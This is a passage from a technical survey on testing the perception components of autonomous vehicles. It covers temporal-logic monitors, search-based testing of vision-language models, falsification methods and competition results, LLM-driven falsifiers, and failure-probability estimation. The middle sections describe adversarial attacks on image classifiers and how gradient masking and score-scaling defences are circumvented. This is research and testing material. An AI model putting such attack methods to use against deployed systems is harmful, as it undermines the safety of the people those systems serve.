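Scores for single frames miss errors that appear only when one frame is compared with the next. Hekmatnejad and colleagues recount that in the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, several sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the perception system did not classify her consistently and so could not predict her path. Signal temporal logic has no direct way to refer to "every object in this frame", because it describes a fixed set of signals and the number of objects changes between frames.

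Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), introduced in 2018, adds variables for objects and for frames. Fainekos, Ben Amor and colleagues (2020), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles*, a patent application by its inventors, give this example: whenever an object is classified as a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7, it must remain a cyclist with a confidence above 0.6 for the next five frames. As a formula:

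$$\Box\, x.\,\forall id@x.\Big(\big(C(x,id)=\text{cyclist} \land P(x,id)>0.7\big) \rightarrow \Box\, y.\big(x \le y \le x+5 \rightarrow C(y,id)=\text{cyclist} \land P(y,id)>0.6\big)\Big)$$

Here □ means "always", $x$ and $y$ store frame numbers, $id@x$ is an object detected in frame $x$, and $C$ and $P$ are its class and confidence.

TQTL's quantitative semantics use the same minimum and maximum rules as signal temporal logic. "For all objects" is a minimum over the objects in the frame, and "there exists an object" is a maximum. Classes, unlike confidences, have no distance between them, so $C = \text{cyclist}$ has the value +∞ if true and −∞ if false. A predicate about an object that is missing from the frame also has the value −∞.

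The six KITTI frames show what these rules do. SqueezeDet reported the following for the object with tracking number 2:

| Frame | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cyclist | 0.75 |
| 1 | Cyclist | 0.57 |
| 2 | Pedestrian | 0.65 |
| 3 | Cyclist | 0.59 |
| 4 | Pedestrian | 0.80 |
| 5 | Cyclist | 0.62 |

In frame 0, the "if" part has the value 0.75 − 0.7 = 0.05. The "then" part has the value −∞, because the object is a pedestrian in frame 2. The implication has the value max(−0.05, −∞) = −0.05. No cyclist has a confidence above 0.7 in any other frame, so every other value is positive and the whole formula has the value −0.05.

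The value has the correct sign, but its magnitude measures how far the first confidence exceeded 0.7, not how badly the detector lost the cyclist afterwards. If the class had stayed the same and the confidence had dipped to 0.57, the value would have been nearly the same, at −0.03. If the confidence in frame 0 had been 0.69, these six frames would have satisfied the requirement despite the class changes.

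Fainekos and colleagues ran SqueezeDet on a KITTI video in which the car follows a cyclist, and their monitor returned a negative value. In frames 84 and 85 the detector had found a pedestrian where the cyclist was. They then relaxed the formula so that a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position, with a confidence above 0.6, would also do, and the same video satisfied it. Whether the relaxation is reasonable depends on the software that predicts movement, which may or may not cope with a cyclist who briefly turns into a pedestrian. (On the six frames above, the relaxed formula still fails, by 0.03, because of the 0.57 in frame 1. The changes of class no longer matter.)

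### Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic

TQTL can compare the attributes of boxes, but it has no operators for the regions they cover. Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which Hekmatnejad and colleagues built on it, adds intersection, union and area, in two or three dimensions. One of their requirements is that the camera takes pictures fast enough for each newly detected car to overlap its own first box, by at least 10% of the later box's area, in the next three frames. With $\text{new}(id)$ as shorthand for "absent from the previous frame", and with the restriction to cars written out, the formula is

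$$\Box\,\forall id_1@x.\Big(\text{new}(id_1) \land C(id_1)=\text{car} \rightarrow \Box\big(1 \le \mathcal F - x \le 3 \rightarrow \forall id_2.\,(id_1 = id_2 \rightarrow \tfrac{\mathrm{Area}(\sigma(id_1)\,\sqcap\,\sigma(id_2))}{\mathrm{Area}(\sigma(id_2))} \ge 0.1)\big)\Big)$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the current frame number, $\sigma(id)$ is the region inside an object's box, and $\sqcap$ is the intersection of two regions.

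STPL has Boolean semantics, so its monitor returns only True or False, but this particular formula could also be given a graded value. In the three frames after it first appears, the car at the left overlaps its first box by at least 89%, so the min/max rules would give the formula a value of about 0.79.

Another of their requirements is that if a pedestrian's confidence is above 0.8, it must stay above 0.7 for a second, and the box must not overlap any other. The six frames satisfy this only because no pedestrian's confidence exceeds 0.8, so the condition is never met. The highest confidence is exactly 0.80, in frame 4, and one frame later the detector labeled the same object a cyclist. A graded monitor would have returned 0, showing that the frames only just passed, which the Boolean verdict hides.

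The frames violate several other requirements. Object 2 changes class, and its confidence drops by 24% between frames 0 and 1, where the limit is 10% within two seconds. Some objects vanish within two frames of first appearing. In a pair of laser scans from nuScenes, another driving dataset, a car ahead appears only in the second scan, which violates a requirement that approaching cars must not appear suddenly.

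These checks compare the detector's output in one frame with its output in another, without using ground truth, as the flipping test for Martian terrain compares two versions of one picture. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also applied such a check to KITTI's human-made ground-truth labels, treating them as a detector's output. They required that any object that disappears away from the picture's edges must have been hidden by another object. They checked the cars labelled "largely occluded" and found inconsistent labels in 17 of the 21 videos. In one video of 390 frames, the monitor found three such labels in under two seconds.

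Like the flipping test, these checks miss any mistake that the detector makes consistently, such as calling a cyclist a pedestrian in every frame. They also depend on accurate tracking. The researchers assigned the tracking numbers in the SqueezeDet videos by hand, but number 3 belongs to the person on the bicycle in frame 0 and to a pedestrian about 250 pixels away in frame 1. If the overlap requirement covered every new object instead of only cars, it would fail there because of the tracking, not the camera or the detector.

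Checking a general STPL formula can take impractically long because the problem is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory). Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a restricted class of formulas that can be checked in polynomial time, and their open-source tool checks such formulas on recorded data. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that checks formulas in TQTL, extended with spatial operators, while the system is operating.

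### Descriptions in words

When a vision-language model returns a paragraph, there are no boxes whose overlap can be measured and no single correct answer to compare it with. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) introduces ISU-Test, which tests such models on pictures of car interiors. Carmakers want these models to detect, for example, that the driver is holding a phone or that a baby is in the car. ISU-Test renders each picture from a list of features, including the driver's build, expression and seat belt, the lighting, the luggage and the child seat, so the correct description is known. Sorokin and Friedl tested two prototypes from BMW and three general-purpose models from 2025.

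In the question-answering task, the model picks an answer from a fixed list for each feature. The score adds up the weights of the features it gets right:

$$F_{\text{qa}} = \sum_i w_i \cdot \mathbf 1\{\hat f_i = f_i\}.$$

Gender, emotion, cola can and cola bottle each have a weight of 0.05. The other eight features, including the seat belt, phone, luggage and child, each have a weight of 0.10, so a perfect answer scores 1. (The paper's formula also divides by the number of features, which would cap the score at 1/12 and doesn't fit its results.) BMW's experts helped choose the weights. Missing an unfastened seat belt lowers the score as much as getting both the driver's gender and emotion wrong.

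In the captioning task, the model describes the scene freely. ISU-Test fills in a template to make a reference caption and compares the two texts using four scores:

- embedding similarity, which turns each whole text into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning and measures the angle between the two lists;
- BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that the texts share;
- METEOR, which matches single words, allowing for synonyms and different endings, and takes word order into account;
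- BERTScore, which compares the texts word by word, using numbers that represent each word in its context.

In the general method, a caption is a failure if all four scores are at or below their thresholds. In the experiments, Sorokin and Friedl applied a threshold to only one score, $F_{llm}$, and set it at 0.65 after preliminary trials. They never define $F_{llm}$, but it may be embedding similarity, which comes first in their list.

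Similarity to a reference is a weak specification. Their 55-word sample caption includes the sentence "The driver is not wearing a safety belt." A model that reproduced the whole caption without the word "not" would get a BLEU score of about 0.95 despite reversing the most important fact. Conversely, a caption that scored 0.56 counted as a failure. They attribute this to the caption omitting the driver's gender and seat-belt status, but it describes the driver as "buckled into the driver's seat".

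### Moving the cut-off

Sorokin and Friedl compared random search with a genetic algorithm that generates new scenes from low-scoring ones and also favours variety. The table gives the percentage of tested scenes that counted as failures at each threshold.

| Task and threshold | GPT-5-Chat, guided | GPT-5-Chat, random | Gemini-2.5-Flash, guided | Gemini-2.5-Flash, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, 1.0 | 88.2 | 71.7 | 60.0 | 38.2 |
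| Questions, 0.9 | 46.5 | 18.7 | 29.7 | 4.2 |
| Questions, 0.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 | 15.2 | 1.5 |
| Questions, 0.7 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Captions, 0.8 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 87.5 |
| Captions, 0.7 | 88.0 | 72.3 | 58.3 | 27.5 |
| Captions, 0.6 | 36.3 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 4.0 |
| Captions, 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

Guided search did better on both models in every row, and on both BMW prototypes at every question threshold from 1.0 to 0.7. The third general-purpose model, the small MoonDream2, got at least one answer wrong in every scene, and guided search had no clear advantage on its captions. The size of the measured advantage depends on the threshold. The paper's headline figure of ten times as many failures comes from Gemini at a threshold of 0.8. At 1.0, where any wrong answer is a failure, the ratio for Gemini is 1.6.

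The threshold also affects which model looks worse. Under guided search, GPT-5-Chat failed far more often than Gemini at a threshold of 1.0, but Gemini failed more often at 0.8. The weights probably explain this. GPT-5-Chat's most common mistake was to label a happy driver as serious, which lowers the score by 0.05, while Gemini most often got the direction of the baby seat wrong, which lowers it by 0.10.

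The choice between "below" and "at or below" the threshold also changes which answers count as failures. The general definition counts a score equal to the threshold as a failure. At a threshold of 1.0, this would fail every perfect answer, so the experiment uses "below 1.0" there. An answer whose only error is one missed seat belt scores exactly 0.9, so at a threshold of 0.9 it fails only under "at or below".

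For captions, the failure rate rises most steeply around the threshold of 0.65. Between 0.6 and 0.7, GPT-5-Chat's failure rate under guided search rises from 36% to 88%, and Gemini's from 19% to 58%. Slightly different preliminary trials could have led to a different threshold, and so to quite different failure counts from the same captions.

### Rendered scenes and real ones

To test whether the results hold for photographs, the researchers rebuilt 53 of the rendered scenes in a real car, with three volunteers as drivers and a doll as the baby. Three people judged that every photograph showed the same scene as its rendering. The lighter BMW prototype answered the questions three times for each picture, and the researchers took the majority answer for each feature. For 89% of the features, its answers were either right for both the photograph and the rendering or wrong for both. Most disagreements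 involved luggage behind the seats or a black belt on a black shirt.

Sorokin and Friedl conclude that failures found in simulation largely transfer to real cars, but the 89% agreement doesn't establish this, because it also counts features that the model got right in both the renderings and the photographs. A model that was wrong on 5% of the features in each version would reach 90% agreement even if none of its errors occurred in both. The share of rendered errors that reappear in the photographs would measure transfer directly.

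### When the score comes first

A classifier's label is first judged right or wrong, and the margin is then constructed so that its sign agrees with that verdict. With captions, the tester starts with a score and creates the verdict by choosing a cut-off. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) defines search-based testing in general this way, with a fitness function that gives each test a number and an oracle that turns the number into a pass or fail. In the paper's lane-keeping example, the number is the car's greatest distance from the centre line and the cut-off is where the car leaves its lane, so the verdict has a meaning of its own, whereas no comparable event occurs at a caption score of 0.65.

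A failure count for captions is therefore hard to interpret without its cut-off, and a comparison between two models is more reliable if it holds over a range of cut-offs. A tester could also have people judge a sample of captions and choose the cut-off that best matches their judgements. Where the scene's features are known, as in ISU-Test, a program could more directly extract the details about the seat belt, the phone and the child from the caption and compare each with the scene. The verdict then no longer depends on a similarity threshold, provided that the program correctly interprets words such as "buckled".

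## How pass/fail and graded feedback guide the search for failures

A falsifier can use the monitor's results to pick the next scene as well as to count failures. In ISU-Test, the guided search used low scores to move from poor answers to worse ones, which it could not have done with a pass/fail monitor before the first failure. How much a graded score helps depends on the search method, since some methods use the size of each score, some use only the order of the scores, and some do not use the monitor's results to pick scenes.

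### What each search method uses

Random sampling and the Halton sequence choose scenes without using the monitor's output. The Halton sequence still has an advantage over random sampling, which is easiest to see with a single parameter. Its first 1,023 points (in base 2) lie exactly 1/1,024 of the range apart, so at least one must land in any failing stretch that covers a thousandth of the range. The same number of random points misses such a stretch 36% of the time. The guarantee weakens as the number of parameters grows.

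The cross-entropy method draws a batch of scenes from a probability distribution, keeps those that score below a threshold, and refits the distribution to them before drawing the next batch. The refit uses only whether each scene scored below the threshold, so the method can run on pass/fail feedback. But if one scene in 1,000 fails, a batch of 100 has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure, and without one the method has nothing to refit to. With a graded score, it can keep the lowest-scoring tenth of any batch and lower the threshold from round to round.

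Evolutionary search keeps the lowest-scoring scenes as parents and makes new scenes by combining and slightly changing them. Its usual forms use only the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten does not affect the search.

Simulated annealing makes a small random change to the current scene and compares the two scores. If the new score is lower, it moves to the new scene. If the new score is higher by $\Delta$, it still moves with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ falls during the search. A scene that scores 0.5 worse is accepted 61% of the time at $T = 1$ but only 0.7% of the time at $T = 0.1$. Early on, the search can therefore climb out of a dip that contains no failure. Here the size of the scores does matter, because multiplying them by ten has the same effect as dividing the temperature by ten. (Dreossi and colleagues list simulated annealing as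 a passive sampler, whereas VerifAI's *Search Techniques*, part of the toolkit's documentation, lists it as active. The method as described here is active, since every move depends on a score.)

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. For each untested scene, the model gives a predicted score $m$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$. The probability of a failure is then $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A scene with $m = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$ has a 2% chance of failing. One with $m = 3$ and $\sigma = 3$ has a better predicted score but a 16% chance of failing, because its uncertainty is much larger. *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi, 2017) draws the next test at random, weighting each candidate by this probability.

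| Method | What it uses | With a pass/fail monitor, while every test passes |
|---|---|---|
| Random, Halton | Nothing | Continues as usual |
| Cross-entropy | Which scenes scored below the threshold | Has nothing to refit to |
| Evolutionary search | The order of the scores | Picks parents at random |
| Simulated annealing | Differences between scores | Wanders at random |
| Bayesian optimisation | The scores themselves | Spreads tests over untested regions |

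The last row is the least bad outcome, and statistical models designed for yes/no results can improve on it.

### One failing setting in a thousand

Suppose a scene has one parameter with 1,000 settings, and exactly one of them causes a failure. Random sampling needs 1,000 tests on average to find it, or about 500 if it never repeats a setting. With repeats allowed, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 tests miss it.

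Suppose one of 1,000 numbered settings causes a failure, and the monitor returns a score that falls steadily towards that setting from both sides. The tester tries settings 500 and 501. The failure is on the side with the lower score, so the tester can rule out the other half of the settings. Repeating this finds the failure within ten pairs, or about 20 tests. A pass/fail monitor would almost always return "pass" for both settings in the first pair, so the tester would not learn which half contains the failure.

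The score doesn't have to be informative everywhere. If it slopes only in the tenth of the range that lies within 50 settings of the failure, random sampling reaches the slope after about 10 tests, and a search along the slope needs about a dozen more. Such a score is nearly as good as one that slopes over the whole range. A score that falls towards the wrong end is worse than none, because the same procedure then settles on a passing setting and stays there.

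### Bisection between a pass and a failure

Boolean feedback becomes much more useful once the tester has found one failure. The tester can then test the scene halfway between a passing scene and a failing one. This midpoint replaces the passing scene if it passes and the failing scene if it fails. Each test halves the distance between the two scenes, so $k$ tests locate a failure boundary to within $2^{-k}$ times the original distance.

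Say a network detects the cones when they are 40 metres away and misses them at 8 metres, with everything else the same. Five tests narrow the 32-metre gap to 1 metre, and ten narrow it to about 3 centimetres. The number of tests doesn't depend on how many parameters differ between the two scenes, because the search follows the straight line that joins them. The parameters must have meaningful values in between, so the search can't be used on a choice such as lorry or bicycle.

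Bisection finds only one boundary on that line, even if the network fails, recovers and fails again between 40 and 8 metres. It may also miss the failing scene nearest to the passing one, because a smaller change in another direction may cause a failure. Researchers who attack image classifiers have worked on finding the nearest failure, and their attacks provide the best-measured comparison of graded and Boolean feedback.

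### Attacks on classifiers with three kinds of feedback

An attacker who has the network's parameters can compute the gradient of the margin, which is how much a small change to each pixel value would raise or lower the margin. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, one backward pass through the network gives all 150,528 partial derivatives. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which succeeded on every image in their tests, uses gradients of this kind.

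Score-based attacks use only the network's scores for each class. They change the image, send it to the network and keep the change if the margin falls. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes the usual goal as making the margin negative within fixed limits on the number of queries and the amount of change to the image. Square Attack, from 2020, does this by adding square patches of noise at random and often needs only a few dozen queries, according to *Random Logit Scaling* (2026).

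Decision-based attacks use only the label that the network outputs. *Random Logit Scaling* reports that they need thousands of queries, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports up to tens of thousands. These figures suggest that graded feedback reduces the number of queries by a factor of a hundred or more, although the two kinds of attack usually solve different problems. In the formulation given in *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a score-based attack starts from the original image and stops at the first error within a permitted distance. A decision-based attack starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and uses its queries to bring that image as close to the original as possible.

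Methods for finding failures from pass/fail feedback alone have improved a great deal. Boundary Attack (2018) took random steps along the boundary between right and wrong answers, drifting towards the original image, and made little use of its earlier queries. HopSkipJump (2020) uses bisection to reach the boundary, estimates the boundary's orientation from the labels of nearby images, takes a step, and bisects again. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that used queries more efficiently than 13 earlier ones on two standard image datasets.

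Their attack belongs to a family that searches over directions. Let $\theta$ be a direction in which to change the image, and let $f(\theta)$ be the distance in that direction at which the label first becomes wrong. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest $f$. Bisection measures $f(\theta)$, so the attacker gets a graded value from pass/fail verdicts alone, though each measurement takes perhaps ten or more queries.

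A comparison between two directions is much cheaper. To learn whether a slightly different direction is better, the attacker goes the same distance $f(\theta)$ in the new direction and looks at the label. If the label is wrong, the boundary in that direction is nearer, and if it is right, the boundary is further away. One yes/no query therefore gives the sign of the slope. After $q$ such queries in random directions at right angles to each other, the attacker adds up the directions with the signs they received. Xu and colleagues prove that the result has an expected squared cosine with the true gradient of

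$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image and a cosine of 1 would mean perfect alignment.

If the attacker could measure the exact slope in each of the $q$ directions, the expected squared cosine would be $q/d$. By this measure, for large $q$, a yes-or-no answer on the boundary gives $2/\pi$, or about 64%, as much information about direction as an exact number would. Decision-based attacks need many queries mostly because they must reach the boundary and return to it after every step.

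The number of dimensions matters far more than the kind of feedback. With 200 queries on a 150,528-value image, the typical cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.03 from signs and 0.04 from exact slopes, both poor. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that label-only attacks rapidly lose efficiency as the dimension grows. In a semantic feature space with 12 continuous parameters, 12 yes/no tests give a typical cosine of 0.82. Boolean feedback should therefore be good enough to explore the boundary around a failing scene once a tester has found one, provided the boundary is reasonably smooth and the parameters have sensible scales.

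Information from outside the network also helps. Zheng and colleagues found that the most query-efficient score-based attacks also had a surrogate, a second network that the attacker can examine freely. Xu and colleagues add surrogates to their label-only attack for the same reason. Zheng and colleagues also found that images far from the boundary required more queries with every kind of query-based attack.

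### When gradients and scores mislead

A gradient-based attack can fail on a network even when small changes to an image would cause errors. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding, so the computed gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow. A slightly larger change may still produce a wrong label. Researchers call this gradient masking. Defensive distillation had the same effect because it made most softmax outputs round to 0.

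Gradient masking made many defences look much stronger than they were. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of these completely and one partially.

A label-only attack can expose gradient masking because it never uses the gradient. If it finds errors within a distance where a gradient-based attack found none, the gradient was misleading. A tester searching scenes can similarly run random tests alongside a guided search and check whether the random tests find failures in places the guided search had treated as safe.

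AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released in 2020, made this kind of cross-check a standard procedure. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail. Three use gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only scores, so it can still succeed when the gradients are useless. One of the gradient-based attacks replaces the usual objective with the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If a defence makes all logits 80 times larger, the margin and the gap grow by the same factor, so the objective stays the same. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case it found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

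Scores can be masked too. The *Random Logit Scaling* defence multiplies the logits by a random factor. Suppose a change to the image lowers the true margin from 0.5 to 0.4, but the factor is 1 for the first query and 2 for the second. The attacker sees the margin rise from 0.5 to 0.8 and discards a useful change. The scaling never changes the predicted label, so it doesn't affect a decision-based attack. A company testing its own network can turn such a defence off, but someone testing a model on another company's server may not know it is there.

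### Plateaus, local minima and repeated failures

A robustness value can mislead when it is constant over a large region, as in the cruise-control runs, where the smallest margin was always the one at time zero. In such a region, an active sampler does no better than it would with pass/fail results.

The value may also fall towards a point that isn't a failure. Silvetti and colleagues construct a case with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two requirements that must both hold. The value of the first gets close to zero near $x = 0$ but never becomes negative. The value of the second is comfortably positive except for two narrow dips, near 0.7 and 0.85, where it fails. The robustness value of "both hold" is the smaller of the two, so it draws the search towards $x = 0$, where there is nothing to find. A search that modelled this combined value needed 55 evaluations on average. When the program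 modelled each requirement separately and combined the probabilities of failure, it needed 17. (The formula printed for the first requirement, $x^2 + 1$, would never be the smaller value, so it is presumably a misprint.)

This problem differs from the scale problem because it could arise even if both requirements were in metres. It comes from reducing several results to one number before the search receives them. A monitor that returns the separate values avoids it without extra simulation.

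The third objection is that a sampler tends to stay near a failure it has found, because scores there are low, and so may return hundreds of versions of the same problem. Dreossi and colleagues describe active samplers as efficient at generating similar counterexamples and recommend passive samplers for diverse sets.

A count of failures can hide how concentrated they are in a few kinds. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested an automated emergency-braking system with a pedestrian crossing the road. One search ran every scenario in a detailed simulator and found 76 failures per run on average. Another used a trained model to predict scores, skipped the simulation when the prediction seemed reliable, and found 164. But when the researchers grouped all failures by features such as speed and distance, the first search had covered 60% of the groups and the second only 11%.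 A search can therefore find more failures but fewer kinds of them. The experiment doesn't show that graded feedback causes this concentration, because both searches used graded values and the same evolutionary algorithm. The researchers' own method, which sent each scenario to either a fast or a detailed simulator, found 247 failures per run and covered 94% of the groups.

### Ways to keep a guided search exploring

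Restarts are the simplest remedy for local minima. If a search from a random starting point has a 20% chance of reaching a failure, ten independent searches have an 89% chance of reaching at least one. Restarts also produce more varied failures, because different starting points may lead to different ones. They don't help much when a plateau covers most of the space.

A more systematic approach divides the space into regions and keeps track of how often the search has visited each one. Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, do this with a method known from computer Go. An upper layer picks a region, and a lower layer searches inside it for the lowest robustness value. The upper layer prefers the region with the highest value of

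$$\left(1 - \frac{R}{R_{\max}}\right) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}},$$

where $R$ is the lowest robustness value found in the region, $R_{\max}$ is the highest such value for any region, $n$ is the number of visits to the region, $N$ is the total number of visits, and $c$ sets the weight of exploration.

If $c = 0.2$ and $R_{\max} = 10$, a region A that has reached a robustness value of 2 after 50 visits scores 0.80 + 0.08 = 0.88, and a region B that has reached 6 after one visit scores 0.40 + 0.56 = 0.96. The search therefore goes to B next, although A has come closer to a failure. The same algorithm also works if the monitor returns only pass or fail. $R$ is then the same for every region until the first failure, so the first term is zero everywhere and the method visits the regions evenly.

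Testers can also add an objective that rewards scenes unlike the failures already found, as ISU-Test does. This requires a measure of how different two scenes are, so testers must again decide how many metres of difference count as much as a change of colour.

Coverage-guided testing takes its feedback from inside the network instead. The tester records, for example, which artificial neurons have been strongly active in the tests so far, and favours inputs that activate new ones. This gives the search a direction even when every test passes and the robustness value is flat. The assumption is that exercising more of the network reveals more errors. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the approach and lists the connection between coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge. Coverage is therefore better used alongside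 a robustness value than in place of it.

### How the search found the orange car

Graded feedback worked in the traffic cone scenario. The specification, written in metric temporal logic, required the car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot while changing lanes. The falsifier used the robustness value of this specification to choose small changes to an initial scene, and so found the orange car that hid the cones from the network.

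The specification doesn't include colour, so colour could affect ρ only through the car's driving. If the network detects the cones a little later as the car behind them becomes more orange, the lane change starts later, the car passes closer to the cones, and ρ falls, so the search can follow the falling values from red or yellow towards orange. If detection works perfectly up to some shade and then fails at once, the search has to find orange by chance. Dreossi and colleagues say that active samplers found such scenes efficiently, but they give no number of simulations and no comparison with random sampling, so we can't tell which of these happened. Random sampling could also find orange easily if it covers a reasonable share of the colour range.

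### What falsification competitions show

Falsification tools for control systems have been compared directly with random search. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify systems combining software and physical processes, has a falsification category. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 results. Eight tools took part, and the organisers included uniform random sampling for comparison. Each tool was to search for a violation of every requirement ten times, with up to 1,500 simulations per search.

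The table gives the average number of simulations when all tools had to use the same form of input signal. If a tool failed in any of its ten searches, the number of successes comes first, and the average covers only the successful searches. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning and rewards each step by its contribution to a violation. ForeSee avoids comparing robustness values on different scales, and GLLMPro gets inputs from a language model.

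| Requirement | Random | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 of 10 | 30.7 | 8 of 10, 472.6 | 1 |
| After a shift into first gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | 20.5 | 40.7 | 34.0 | 36.4 |
| The same for fourth gear | 47.9 | 23.3 | 40.4 | 161 |
| If engine speed stays below 3,000 for 30 seconds, speed stays below 50 for the first 8 | 472.2 | 53.3 | 252.4 | 9 of 10, 316.7 |

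Random sampling never violated the first requirement, because doing so takes sustained hard acceleration. The robustness value for this requirement is 120 minus the highest speed, so it falls steadily toward a violation as the car goes faster. But two tools that use robustness values, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, also failed in all ten searches. Random sampling found a violation every time on the other nine requirements for the same car, and on the first-gear requirement it needed fewer simulations than any of the three tools shown.

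This is partly because a gear is a whole number, so a robustness value based on it can take only a few levels. ATheNA lets engineers combine the robustness value with a hand-made score, but for both gear requirements in the table, the robustness value's weight was zero. Using only the hand-made scores, ATheNA still needed an average of 85.9 simulations for first gear and 119 for fourth, more than random sampling in both cases.

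The form of the input signals had a larger effect than most choices of feedback. In another part of the competition, where teams could choose the form, random sampling found a violation of the first-gear requirement in only one of ten searches, after 923 simulations. In the searches shown in the table, it found one in all ten, after an average of 20.5 simulations. A tester of perception components makes the same kind of decision when choosing the scene parameters and their ranges.

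The organisers declared no winner. In 2026, no tool found a violation for the steam condenser, a benchmark controlled by a neural network. FReaK had found one in all ten searches in 2025, but it did not enter in 2026.

### Language models as falsifiers

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) examines how GLLMPro violated the speed requirement with its first simulation, before it had received any feedback. The paper's tool, LLM-Falsifier, gives a language model the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the ten most recent tests, with their outputs, their robustness values (ρ) and the moment that determined each value. The model proposes one new input, a simulator runs it, and the result goes into the next prompt.

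Using GPT-5-mini, LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of 21 requirements, including two ties, when compared with the best 2025 competition tool on each. On six requirements, it succeeded with the first simulation in all ten searches. Another model's written reasoning on the speed requirement shows why. It proposed full throttle and no braking because these would make the car go fast, whereas a numerical optimiser has no information about what a throttle is.

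To separate the effects, the researchers gave the smaller GPT-5-nano prompts with increasing amounts of information. These are its results on three requirements, with up to 100 simulations per search:

| Prompt contains | Speed below 120 | Engine speed and car speed | Gaps between five cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness values only | 9 of 10, 25.2 | 7 of 10, 42.6 | 10 of 10, 12.0 |
| + names and requirement | 10 of 10, 1.4 | 9 of 10, 33.9 | 5 of 10, 59.0 |
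| + outputs over time | 10 of 10, 1.4 | 10 of 10, 15.3 | 4 of 10, 49.5 |
| + the moment that determined ρ | 10 of 10, 1.2 | 10 of 10, 9.7 | 7 of 10, 29.0 |

The added information helped a great deal on the first two requirements but hurt on the third, perhaps because the obvious idea was wrong and the model kept using it. Success on the first try doesn't always indicate understanding. GPT-5-nano succeeded immediately on one magnet-controller requirement even when the prompt left out the names and the requirement, so any natural first guess was probably enough. The car benchmark has also been public since about 2015, so it may have been in the models' training data.

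The language model also got stuck where the robustness value had plateaus. With GPT-5-mini, LLM-Falsifier found no violations of the first-gear or fourth-gear requirement. With the smaller open model gpt-oss-20b, it found a violation of the fourth-gear requirement in one of ten searches. The comparison is somewhat unfair because LLM-Falsifier was limited to 100 simulations and the other tools to 1,500, but FReaK needed fewer than nine on average for each of these requirements. On another magnet requirement, LLM-Falsifier succeeded in one of ten searches, after 97 simulations, while random sampling succeeded every time, after 38.6 simulations on average.

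Each step with GPT-5-mini took 82 seconds on the car benchmark. A test in the detailed simulator of the emergency-braking study took about 30 seconds, so a language model that slow would have to find a failure in roughly a quarter as many tests to save time. None of the competition's benchmarks includes a camera or a perception network. Scene parameters have meaningful names, so a language model might well guess that an orange car could hide orange cones. It would probably have more trouble guessing failures caused by quirks of the training data, which the names don't reveal.

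## Estimating how often the component fails

Almost any large vision network fails on some input, so one more counterexample rarely settles whether the network is good enough to use. A developer also wants to know the network's failure probability in operation. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, write it as

$$P = \int \mathbf 1\{s(x) \ge 0\}\; p(x)\, dx.$$

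Here $p(x)$ describes how likely each input is in operation, and $s(x)$ is a graded value with the opposite sign to a robustness value, so zero or more means a violation. For a classifier, $s$ is the negative of the margin. The indicator $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is a Boolean verdict, equal to 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so it ignores how badly the network failed. Two testers who use different scales or units will therefore get the same failure probability if the same inputs count as violations under both scores.

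An average score can't replace the probability of failure. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) compared two neural-network drivers in a racing game. Their average rewards were almost the same (903 and 899), but the probability of a disastrous drive, with a reward of 150 or less, was about 2.5 in 100,000 for one and 1 in 100,000 for the other.

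### Why a search's failure count is not a rate

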